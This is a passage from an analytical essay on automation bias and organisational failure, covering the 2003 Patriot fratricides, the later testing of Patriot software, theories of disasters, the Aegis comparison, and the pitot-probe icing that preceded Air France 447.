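Training reinforced the rule. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills", and Hawley explains that units taught soldiers to fight an air battle much as they taught them to set up the equipment or pack it for a move. Soldiers mastered a fixed routine, and evaluators checked that they could perform it. A crew that passed could reasonably think itself ready for combat, although nobody had checked whether it could recognise a case that the routine did not fit. The board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to so limited a standard.

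The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the battery's control station and at the battalion's command post. Hawley adds that after the 1991 war it had reduced its crews' experience and training. Automation had made it harder for operators to exercise judgement, and the Army was giving that task to people with less practice.

The last factor leading to the shootdowns was automation bias, which means relying on an automated system's output more than its reliability warrants. Hawley does not blame the operators, who did what the Army had trained them to do. No single decision had created the conditions for the bias. Patriot had moved gradually from manual to supervisory control over about 25 years, while training, procedures and staffing changed little.

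Hawley's model is persuasive about why crews did not question the screen, but it is too broad to show how much each cause contributed. The same crews, with the same culture and training, also dealt with nine real ballistic missiles, and any change that made them slower to fire at aircraft might also have slowed their response to missiles. The model also gives little weight to failures of radio and identification equipment, which the official inquiries treated as much more central.

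### The British and American inquiries

The Ministry of Defence summary lists eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Five concerned Patriot: its criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's own IFF, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

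The very broad classification criteria were a design weakness. They covered anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board believed that with that picture, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

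IFF failed on both sides. The Patriot battery could interrogate aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using in Iraq. The board suspected that poor communications had made it harder for the battery to get the codes. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power supply failure. If that disabled the entire IFF set, the missing Mode 1 codes would have made no difference, but the board still counted them as a contributory factor.

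Like the soldiers on the ground, the Tornado's crew probably had no indication that their equipment was wrong. Some power failures in the IFF set triggered no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home with a failed IFF, but Main and Williams could have used them only if they had known about the failure. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

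A working IFF set would have saved the Tornado, because a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. But Patriot's criteria would have remained just as broad for the next aircraft whose IFF failed. American officials gave the equipment fault more prominence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found that the transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had followed existing procedures. On the same day, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) stressed to Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

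The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war and called its missile defence a substantial success. Like the British board, it criticised IFF, the batteries' isolation and the reliance on automation. It found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, which was "not exactly a surprise" because the same thing had happened in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

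The Defense Science Board thought the communications problem went well beyond one battery's missing equipment. Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships lacked both the links to share what they saw and the means to match one radar's tracks to another's, and a battery could be "very much alone". Planners tended to assume that this sharing was routine.

The two inquiries differ most in how they would change the engagement itself. The British inquiry criticized the classification criteria, which implies that the system should label objects more accurately. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over what happened after the label appeared. Tighter criteria would help even a crew that never questions the computer, but only with errors that the designers can foresee. More control could let the crew catch unexpected errors, provided they have the time and knowledge to use it.

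Neither public summary mentions the operational tests in which Patriot had misclassified aircraft. The poor performance of IFF is the only weakness that the Defense Science Board describes as already familiar.

### Who knew what

Several weaknesses were involved, and different people knew about each one, so it is too simple to say that the Army knew and did nothing.

| Weakness | Who had noticed it before the war | What reached operators or aircrew |
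|---|---|---|
| Patriot labels aircraft as missiles | Operational testers; Joint Forces Command | Nothing in Patriot training or unit procedures |
| Mode 4 IFF performs poorly | Participants in many exercises | Aircrew had procedures for a failed IFF, but a failure could go unnoticed |
| Patriot displays missiles that do not exist | A battery in Jordan; a battalion in Kuwait | The battalion's crews saw it for themselves; White and his fellow pilots received no warning |
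| Crews trust the computer too much | Hawley, in an unpublished paper | Training encouraged the trust |

The false missile tracks are the clearest case of information that didn't reach the operators. John Pike, who runs the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, found an internal Army briefing posted by mistake on the Fort Bliss website. Riggs reports that it described a Patriot battery in Jordan that had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. Nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about this, and according to the briefing, doing so could have reduced the problem.

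Yet the battalion that later shot down White knew about false tracks. Riggs was with the battalion in Kuwait before the invasion and saw them appear. Once, soldiers were looking at the symbol for an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer was writing daily reports on the problem for higher command, and the battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative.

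Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practise telling them from real ones. Riggs puts the number of false tracks during the war in the hundreds. Arms Control Today reports that Patriot destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and did not engage six others because of where they were going to land. Even if several batteries saw each real missile, a missile symbol may well have been more likely to be false than true. Echo Battery's crew had a general warning, but neither it nor these odds would have helped them decide within seconds what to do about a particular symbol, especially one that looked more convincing than any earlier false track.

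White's father told Riggs that his son and the other pilots in his unit had received no warning except the news of the Tornado. Shortly before he died, White wrote in an email to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

Riggs's account calls for some caution because he describes the Tornado's symbol as a cruise missile in one place and implies a ballistic missile in another, whereas the official inquiries agree that the symbol was for an anti-radiation missile. He is more reliable on what he and his colleagues saw in Kuwait.

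The test reports recorded Patriot's errors but mostly omitted their consequences for the crews. Hawley found early signs of the later human problems in test results, but he also found that the reports never covered whether operators could still control the system effectively or whether their training was adequate. An official who read every report could have learned that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but not that crews who had learned to trust the system were likely to shoot one down. Hawley's 1992 warning was in an unpublished paper, not in the test reports.

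This account depends heavily on Hawley, and outsiders cannot check much of it because the Army's inquiry reports and the full Defense Science Board report are classified. Hawley had read the inquiry reports and quotes phrases from them, but readers cannot see the surrounding text. He also had a stake in the story because the Army had ignored his warning. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he writes that the most surprising thing about his team's assessment was that it held no surprises. But he includes his own professional community among those who missed the problem, which would be unusual if he were only trying to blame others.

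Some parts of Hawley's account are better supported than others. The British board confirms the culture of trust in almost the same words, although it had shared evidence with the American investigators. Joint Forces Command confirms that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft before the war. Hawley is the main public source for the claims that the test findings never entered training and that nobody tested whether crews could compensate. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. Riggs reports that none of the data recorders in White's case were working, so even investigators with full access lacked some of the best evidence.

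### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director who had ordered the launchers brought to ready. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and the board decided there had been enough evidence after the launch to do so. Hawley considers this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by what became clear only afterwards.

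The board had grounds for its conclusion, since the speed data were available at the console and Alpha Battery's officers avoided shooting down the wingman by examining the flight data. But Alpha was farther away and had not yet fired. The tactical director had very little time to realise that the order had caused a launch, suspect the track that two batteries and the command post had accepted, find the contrary evidence and stop the missiles. White's father told NBC News that his son had seen the missiles launch, and that they destroyed his aircraft less than ten seconds later.

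Investigators can tell which item on the screen mattered because they know there was no Iraqi missile. The tactical director in the command post, however, saw what appeared to be a missile about to hit American soldiers, and aborting the engagement would have left them undefended if the missile was real. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

His objection does not apply to every criticism. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing the launchers to ready, and breaking an existing rule can be a fault whatever the outcome. Central Command did not specify in its public summary what the procedures were or who broke them, so it is impossible to judge whether following them would have saved White.

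When Central Command released the summary in December 2004, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted" and that none was planned. The recommended reprimand seems never to have been issued. Dennis White, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible for his son's death. He blamed the Army for not telling all coalition pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

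## Patriot after 2003: why the weakness outlasted the inquiries

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong, which Hawley calls perhaps the most important change it made. But in the same 2017 paper, he wrote that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software. By then, British and American inquiries, the Defense Science Board and Hawley's own team had all described the problem, so a lack of knowledge no longer explains why it persisted.

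### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units in a war, made the quickest change. After the second shootdown, it required batteries to get specific permission for every engagement, even in self-defence. Crews often have no time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more Iraqi missiles to stop. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

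Engineers added a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in Armed Forces Journal. It replaced the standby arrangement, under which an order to make the launchers ready had led to the shootdown of the F/A-18. With Weapon Safe, the launchers can be ready, but nothing fires until an operator consents to the particular engagement. This keeps a ready order from causing an unintended launch, but it does little when the screen mislabels an aircraft and the crew believes the label, because they will then consent to the engagement.

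The Army finally taught the known weakness in training. Instructors added scenarios resembling the 2003 incidents, encouraged trainees to question the system, and showed them how to query it for data that would confirm or contradict a classification. But the Army mostly fitted this into existing courses without making them much longer. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". Officers who knew that a label might be wrong could therefore still struggle to work out what else the object could be.

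Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, identified the main obstacles to better training as short courses, short stays in the job, poor teaching methods, and trainees with little motivation to develop as professionals. The team later tried to show the Army what better teaching would look like. With the air defence school, they had expert operators teach soldiers from a serving unit by deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on specific skills with feedback. The results were good, and units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

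The Army also kept moving people, and Hawley's team found Patriot units to be "very turbulent places". Two wars caused some of the movement, but much of it came from the Army's routine postings. Research on expertise suggests that a job like this takes several years of full-time work to learn properly, and in 2017 crews still did not stay that long. A soldier could see an aircraft misclassified in training and leave the console before developing the judgement to apply the lesson.

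### The 2006 test

In 2006 the Army had a chance to find out whether its repairs worked. It had written a software release, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to address many of the deficiencies that had surfaced in Iraq, and it widened the operational test to try out a new way of commanding a battalion. If the trial succeeded, the decision to fire would move from two people in a van to a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion's command post, much like the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser. The Army needed to know whether the centre's staff would understand the airspace well enough to make more accurate decisions, and whether they could do so in the few seconds available.

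DOT&E's annual report for 2006, *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, describes how the Army tested Patriot between August and November. The Army ran the system against simulated targets at Fort Bliss, tested its links with other air defence units at a centre in Colorado, operated it for a sustained period on a range, and fired at real targets in three flight tests. The Army had only one suitable simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time. The simulator could therefore hardly reproduce how batteries had reinforced each other's false reports before they shot down the F/A-18.

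Hawley's team evaluated human performance in the test and was alarmed before it began. The test unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. It completed the scheduled events, but individuals and crews did not meet the performance objectives. Standards were too low, feedback was poor, and the unit spent too little time on the air battle, its main task in the test. Hawley and his colleagues had described many of these faults in print that March.

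Fratricides happened again during the test. Hawley writes that they were "still all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links, but he does not say how many there were. DOT&E's annual report for 2007 does not mention fratricides. DOT&E reported mixed performance against aircraft and cruise missiles, and a marked improvement since 2002 in how Patriot worked with other units. It also found that PDB-6 had increased some operators' workload and that some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

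The poor preparation also made the fratricides hard to interpret. A test that counts attacks on friendly aircraft measures only the product *p* × (1 − *c*), so it cannot separate the computer's error rate, *p*, from the share of errors that the crew catches, *c*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old software had an error rate of 2 percent and a good crew caught 60 percent of the errors, while the new software had an error rate of 1 percent and a badly trained crew caught only 20 percent:

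Old software, good crew: 0.02 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.008

New software, badly trained crew: 0.01 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.008

The software has become twice as good, but the test shows no improvement. Hawley uses GAO's term "hollow test" for an event that meets the testing requirement but reveals little about the system. Test planners made matters worse by rewriting events to suit what the crews could manage. Hawley later observed that Patriot crews are most likely to repeat the errors of 2003 when a test departs from its script, so an easier script hides the situations that matter most.

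The Army's evaluators had concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of its operators than the training standard provided. Hawley's team nevertheless came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, on the promise that someone would fix the problems later. Similar problems from earlier tests and from the war were still unresolved. By Hawley's account, the formal request for release still described the system as in good order and mostly ignored the human problems.

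### One finding in four tests

DOT&E went on to make much the same criticism of training for a decade.

| Software | Operational test | DOT&E's finding about crews |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | August 2006 to February 2007 | Some operations required expertise above the Army's training standard |
| PDB-6.5 | November 2009 to July 2010 | The system's complexity exceeded the operators' capabilities and training |
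| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Training did not prepare operators for complex engagements |
| PDB-8 | September 2016 to November 2017 | Training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements |

In 2010 DOT&E recommended that the Army improve Patriot training. The recommendation was still open in 2013, when DOT&E added that many of the test unit's experienced operators had moved to units about to deploy, leaving novices to take the test. DOT&E's report for 2016 again listed the recommendation as open, and after the next operational test DOT&E repeated the criticism almost word for word.

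Misclassification is harder to follow because DOT&E put the detailed results in classified reports. DOT&E's annual report for 2009 describes ground tests of PDB-6.5 in late 2008 in which Patriot misclassified some targets and engaged some it should not have. In ground tests of PDB-8 in 2015, Patriot did not always classify targets properly. These were engineering tests, which are meant to find such errors before release. DOT&E did not specify whether the wrongly engaged targets represented friendly aircraft. Hawley's 2017 statement remains the main public evidence that fratricides continued in operational tests.

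The written procedures also had problems. In May 2009 the Army ran an experiment to check the critical tasks that Patriot soldiers perform, but cut it short for lack of time and money. The Army confirmed 19 of the 102 tasks, made minor changes to 19, rewrote 46 and could not test the other 18. DOT&E advised running a full experiment before the PDB-7 test. The Army did not, and so wrote the PDB-7 procedures without examining them thoroughly. In the test, the procedures that crews followed against some threats made the system perform worse.

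### Separate channels for equipment and training

Hawley found an administrative reason why such findings don't lead to changes. When a test shows that the radar breaks down too often and that crews can't handle a complex air battle, the two results go to different people with different obligations.

Army Regulation 700-142 makes a tracked "get well" plan a condition of release, so the programme manager must produce one for the radar fault. Money may run short and the repair may come late, but someone has acknowledged the fault and remains responsible for it.

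More than one command is responsible for the training fault, and none of them had to reply to the evaluator after the PDB-6 test. Hawley believed that only the operations staff at Army headquarters could have ordered them to act.

This arrangement gives officials a reason to record a fault as a training problem rather than a software problem. Patriot's misclassification of aircraft was both, because the computer classified the aircraft wrongly and the crew believed it. A fault recorded as software can hold up a release, but if officials record it as training, the release can go ahead and the fault leaves the list that the evaluator tracks. Programme offices work mainly to schedules and budgets, so they can favour the training label without anyone acting in bad faith. This helps explain why the old Patriot assessments used the label "training issue" so often.

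His own profession had a similar gap. When the Army set up MANPRINT in the mid-1980s, it divided the work into areas such as equipment design, staffing, training and safety, partly to protect the offices that already did each job. The regulation called for the areas to work together but included no way to enforce this. Automation had changed the Patriot operators' job, which changed the training they needed, but no area covered the whole sequence. Specialists kept checking displays and handing out questionnaires as if crews still controlled the system by hand.

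For the years before 2003, it is therefore hard to tell a failure to report from a failure to act. The distinction is easier to draw for the PDB-6 test, because this time Hawley's team did report the human problems, forcefully and with evidence from a war. The air defence school began work on better training, but the request for release still went forward and no command had to produce a plan.

DOT&E's 2016 report allows a rough comparison between the software and training channels. Engineering tests had shown that PDB-8 sent too many IFF queries and was worse at identification than PDB-7. The Army rewrote the software and planned to verify the fix in the operational test that began that September. The same report repeats the training criticism that DOT&E had been making since PDB-6. The training fault had lasted about ten years, compared with about one year for the software fault.

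The comparison isn't entirely fair, since correcting code is much easier than lengthening courses and keeping soldiers in their posts. Equipment problems could last too. Eight of DOT&E's earlier recommendations were still open in 2016. One was for a more reliable radar, and most of the others were for more realistic tests, including a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the weapon that Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for. The Army had not carried out that test by 2006 because it lacked a suitable target, and in 2016 it postponed the test until 2021. A tracked plan evidently helps, but it does not ensure that a problem gets fixed.

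### Theories of organisations that know and do not act

Long before the Patriot failures, the sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters have an incubation period, during which warning signs build up. People overlook or misread the signs because they conflict with what the organisation believes about its hazards, and different groups often hold different pieces of the evidence. The disaster then destroys the old beliefs, and the organisation adjusts.

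Charles Perrow was more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In some systems, the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, which he called complexity, and events follow each other too quickly for anyone to step in, which he called tight coupling. Complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and an organisation cannot fully have both. Accidents in such systems are "normal" in the sense that they will happen sooner or later.

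Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some people run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Their examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks. These organisations defer to experienced people whatever their rank, study small failures closely and stay wary when things go well. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, and also says that Patriot units have never met the standard of a high-reliability organisation.

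In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan examined how NASA came to launch a space shuttle with seals it knew were faulty. Engineers had recorded damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She also described structural secrecy, in which the division of work and the chain of reports keep people from grasping what their colleagues know, even though nobody is hiding anything.

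The political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks further back, to how the military buys software. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he argues that studies of military accidents start too late, after a system has entered service. The Pentagon has traditionally used a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and write the software, and its operators try it out near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much. The process produces confusing displays, leaves developers unaware of how people will use the system, and makes known faults hard to remove.

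Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot control interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it gave the interface to the soldiers anyway. Ding sees a similar problem in the 1991 clock error, because the developers did not know how long crews left the system running.

Each explanation leads to a different expectation about what would happen once the shootdowns had made the weakness obvious.

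| Explanation | Why the weakness persists | What one would expect after 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Incubation (Turner) | Shared beliefs hide scattered warnings | The shock corrects the beliefs and the problem fades |
| Normal accidents (Perrow) | Complex, fast systems fail in unforeseeable ways | Accidents continue in new forms, even with good training |
| Normalisation and structural secrecy (Vaughan) | Officials get used to anomalies, and each office sees only a part | Releases go ahead with familiar problems that officials describe mildly |
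| High reliability | Crews lack experience and wariness | Performance improves only where experienced people stay |
| Late user feedback (Ding) | Operators try the system after its design is fixed | Old faults return in each release until users help with the design |
| Separate channels (Hawley) | Nobody has to answer a finding about training | Training faults last longer than equipment faults |

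### Patriot and Aegis

Aegis, which US Navy warships carry, is much like Patriot, so the two systems show how different organisations handle similar technology. Aegis also tracks aircraft and missiles, assigns them identities and can fire without human action. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, matched the two systems function by function and found them closely comparable, although the services used them differently.

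When Patriot entered service, official guidance was to avoid automatic mode. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. The Navy preferred human decisions and had several qualified sailors work to identify a single radar track, even when Aegis could do it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the IFF equipment might well be "functioning improperly". Patriot crews received no comparable warning about misclassification before 2003.

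The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster either. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats, reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people can fail by ignoring correct information from a machine as well as by trusting a faulty one, especially under stress.

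Ding blames the design of Aegis. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, had argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis went to sea without one, so sailors had to compare altitude readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a fight. Aegis may also have given the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing elsewhere, without alerting the crew. If so, the crew were reading accurate data about the wrong plane. The claim that "Aegis worked correctly" is then true only in the sense that the computer met its specification.

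The CSET comparison is good evidence that an organisation can choose how much its crews trust a machine, but weaker evidence about which choice is safer. Aegis and Patriot crews work in different surroundings, and they have had too few shootdowns to compare rates. The 1991 manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it does not show what that crew had learned. Its advice was of doubtful value too. The Navy told its operators about the weakness, but if time was short and no correct IFF reply came, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy, even though broken equipment could explain the missing reply. A preference for human judgement also did not prevent a later error, when another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down one of the Navy's own jets in 2024. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) linked that error to rushed training and failed equipment.

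### Where the explanations differ

Most of these theories fit most of the facts about Patriot, which is a reason to look for facts that fit one theory and count against another.

Perrow's theory depends on surprise, and the Tornado shootdown was hardly surprising, because operational tests had already shown Patriot mistaking aircraft for missiles. The theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown better. Ding concedes that developers could hardly have foreseen the false missile tracks behind it, which he attributes to radars working close together. Even those tracks were familiar to some crews before the invasion. But the combination of a false track, a standby arrangement that turned a routine order into a launch, and a friendly jet in the missile seeker's field of view was unforeseen. Perrow's theory explains that shootdown well, but it does not explain why the Army left known faults in training uncorrected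 for another decade.

Turner's account fits the period before 2003, when testers, crews in Jordan and Kuwait, and Hawley each had part of the evidence and most of the Army trusted the system. It fits the later period only partly. As Turner would expect, the shock corrected the belief that the system could be trusted, and instructors began teaching crews to doubt the screen. But courses stayed short and people kept moving between posts, so the false belief cannot have been the only reason the problem persisted.

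High-reliability research accurately describes what Patriot units lacked. It is less helpful in explaining why the Army didn't supply it, since the posting system kept breaking up experienced crews. Hawley notes that several of the admired organisations had to build subcultures that put them at odds with their own services. The theory also needs a comparison between Patriot crews who had stayed together for years and crews who had not, which nobody seems to have made. Ding doubts that experience would have made much difference in 2003, given how little time and information the operators had. But one battery examined the flight data and spared the F/A-18's wingman, which suggests that experience could sometimes make a difference, at least for a crew farther from the apparent target.

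The best support for Ding's theory comes from cases other than Patriot. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy surveyed its crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to the ship's touch screens. Operators had been switching off the touch-screen steering to avoid turning the rudder by accident. Ding contrasts this with the 2021 Kabul airlift. The Air Force planned it with software that its own programmers were developing in constant contact with users. When the software had trouble handling the number of flights, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, and that a failure would have done less harm than in his other cases.

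Patriot's testers and developers knew about its misclassification problem and the crews did not, whereas on the McCain the operators knew about the weakness and the designers had not asked them. Earlier feedback from users might have produced better Patriot software, and the lack of it may well explain why misclassification was so hard to remove. It does not explain why nobody covered a known error in the training course while the engineers worked on it. The later releases are hard to explain this way too. Between 2006 and 2017, Patriot went through four rounds of software, each with its own operational test, so the Army did get feedback every few years. It used that feedback to correct the software, but the criticism of training came back each time.

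That pattern supports Hawley's account of separate channels, a specific case of Vaughan's structural secrecy. Vaughan's idea of normalisation fits less well, because it relies on a run of harmless anomalies, such as the reported near misses of 1991, and by 2006 three people had died. DOT&E also did not soften its language, and repeatedly called the training inadequate. The reassuring wording that Vaughan describes appeared in the request to release PDB-6, which an official needed to get signed.

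A simpler explanation is that the Army was fighting two wars, and longer courses and postings would have taken soldiers away from units that needed them. Moving experienced operators from the PDB-7 test unit into units about to deploy may even have been the right decision. But a deliberate trade-off can normally be traced to someone who weighed the risk and accepted it. Hawley describes no such decision, and the rules as he found them did not require anyone to make one.

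He wanted the Army to treat training, doctrine and procedures the way it treats equipment, so that a command receiving a bad test result would have to respond with a plan and let the evaluator track its progress. This change would also be a fair test of his explanation. If the separate channels are the main cause, training faults should start to disappear about as quickly as comparable equipment faults. If cost is the main cause, the commands will produce their plans on time but request instructors and longer postings that the Army decides it cannot afford.

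## Air France 447, 2008–2026: known sensor icing and what pilots were told

Civil aviation already has much of what Hawley wanted for the Army. Airlines report incidents, manufacturers must analyse them, and a regulator can order a repair. In 2008 and early 2009, people at every stage of this system were investigating ice in the speed sensors of two closely related Airbus airliners, the A330 and A340. They had not finished when the sensors iced up on Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. It crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. French judges have since disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France caused the deaths by failing to inform and train the pilots.

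### How ice disconnects the autopilot

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. A computer calculates the airspeed from the difference between the pressure in the tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA), explains how ice can block the probes despite their heaters and drain holes. Some high clouds contain so many ice crystals that the heater cannot melt them as fast as they enter. The crystals pile up inside the tube, and the measured pressure drops. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

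The BEA gives the example of an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet with an airspeed reading of 272 knots. If ice reduces the measured pressure far enough, the reading falls to 97 knots. The displayed altitude drops by about 300 feet, and the wind calculated by the computer changes from a 30-knot headwind to a 249-knot tailwind.

The A330 carries three probes, and its flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speed readings. If one reading strays too far, they discard it and average the other two. This works well when a single probe fails, but the design is weak when ice from one cloud blocks two or three probes at nearly the same time. The computers then have no reliable speed, the autopilot disconnects, and the automatic thrust control usually does too.

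The aircraft also loses its protection against stalling. A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Under the A330's normal control law, the computers limit this angle, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Without reliable speeds, the computers switch to an "alternate" law that has no such limit, and the pilot gets only a synthetic voice repeating "stall". The aircraft also responds differently to sideways movements of the stick.

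When the A330 cruises at high altitude, its angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning, so it needs gentle handling. The pilots have to take over by hand in these conditions, with wrong speed readings and without a protection they have had on almost every flight.

### The earlier events

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed readings in cruise on A330s and A340s from five airlines. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and the stall warning sounded in nine. The longest continuous loss of reliable readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds. Every aircraft stayed within its safe limits.

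The 13 crews coped, but BEA found no sign that any of them had used Airbus's procedure for unreliable speed, in which pilots turn off the automatic systems and set the nose angle and thrust to known values from a table. Four crews had not recognised the problem as unreliable airspeed. In a wider set of 17 events, many crews thought the stall warning made no sense. Yet BEA could explain all the warnings in the cases it had studied by the turbulence and the loss of normal law, so they were genuine.

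A November 2003 incident at the Brazilian airline TAM more closely resembled flight 447. After at least two probes iced up, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times. This crew responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

Airbus learned of 16 likely icing events in cruise between February 2005 and March 2009, nine of them in 2008. It concluded each time that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, and kept the failure in the category "major", the second of four severity levels. The agreed rules did not require Airbus to report events in this category to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA heard of no new cases on these aircraft from November 2005 until September 2008, when the French regulator forwarded a letter from Air Caraïbes. The airline had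 lost speed readings on two A330s and had decided to replace its probes without waiting for an order.

The "major" rating depended on Airbus's assumption that pilots had trained for the procedure. EASA made a similar assumption and did not examine each airline's exercises. The Army had also relied on Patriot crews without testing its assumptions about them. For the A330, flight data and crew reports from the earlier events already provided some discouraging evidence. EASA's guidance counted a condition as unsafe if it could overload pilots so badly that nobody could rely on them to do their tasks properly. BEA does not describe anyone systematically comparing crews' reactions with the procedure before the crash.

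The 16 safe outcomes were weak evidence that the next event would end safely. If one event in 20 ended in a crash, the chance of getting through 16 events without a crash would be 0.95¹⁶, or about 44 percent.

### Replacing the probes

In 2001 the French regulator ordered airlines to replace an early probe model on the A330, probably because of ice crystals or water. The French company Thales made one of the two approved replacements, and the aircraft that flew as flight 447 still had that model in 2009.

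The sensor met the official standard for icing, but that standard covered supercooled water only up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. The 13 events took place between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, all but one in air colder than −40 °C. Airbus's own tests were stricter and included ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might meet.

In September 2007, Airbus recommended a newer Thales airspeed probe that it said did better in heavy rain and severe icing. Air France had seen no such trouble on its long-haul aircraft and decided to fit the new probe only when an old one failed. An Air France aircraft first lost its airspeed readings at high altitude in May 2008. The airline's pilots had reported nine such losses by the end of March 2009, and it found six more in its flight data after the crash.

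When Air France asked in autumn 2008 whether the newer probe would solve the problem, Airbus replied that it was unlikely to help with ice crystals and that no probe could remove the risk entirely. In November, Airbus removed the claim about icing from its recommendation. Thales tested both probes in February 2009 and found that the newer one performed better in ice. In March, EASA decided to leave the replacement voluntary. Airbus passed on the Thales result on 15 April and offered Air France a trial, but the airline chose to replace the probes on its whole A330 and A340 fleet. The first parts arrived on 26 May, and engineers modified the first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash.

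Air France's maintenance department had pressed Airbus for a solution for months, and the airline moved quickly to replace the probes once it had a test result. On 19 May, the airline's safety meeting stopped monitoring the incidents because the replacement was under way. But most of the fleet still had the old probes, and the pilots flying those aircraft faced the same weakness as before.

### What reached the pilots

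Air France also asked Airbus whether the unreliable-speed procedure suited these events. Airbus said it did, but that pilots should perform its memory items, the first steps they must know by heart, only when safety was at risk. Airbus did not think this was the case in cruise. After Air France asked again, Airbus sent advice to airlines on 14 May 2009, 18 days before Flight 447 crashed. The advice included training crews in how to react at high altitude.

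On 6 November 2008, however, Air France sent its A330 and A340 pilots a notice warning them about six events. It described the turbulence, the loss of airspeed readings and the many messages on the screen. It also said the crews had felt no approach to a stall, even though the stall warning had sounded. The notice made four general recommendations but did not repeat the procedure or explain when to use it. The airline's safety bulletin also printed four of the pilots' reports.

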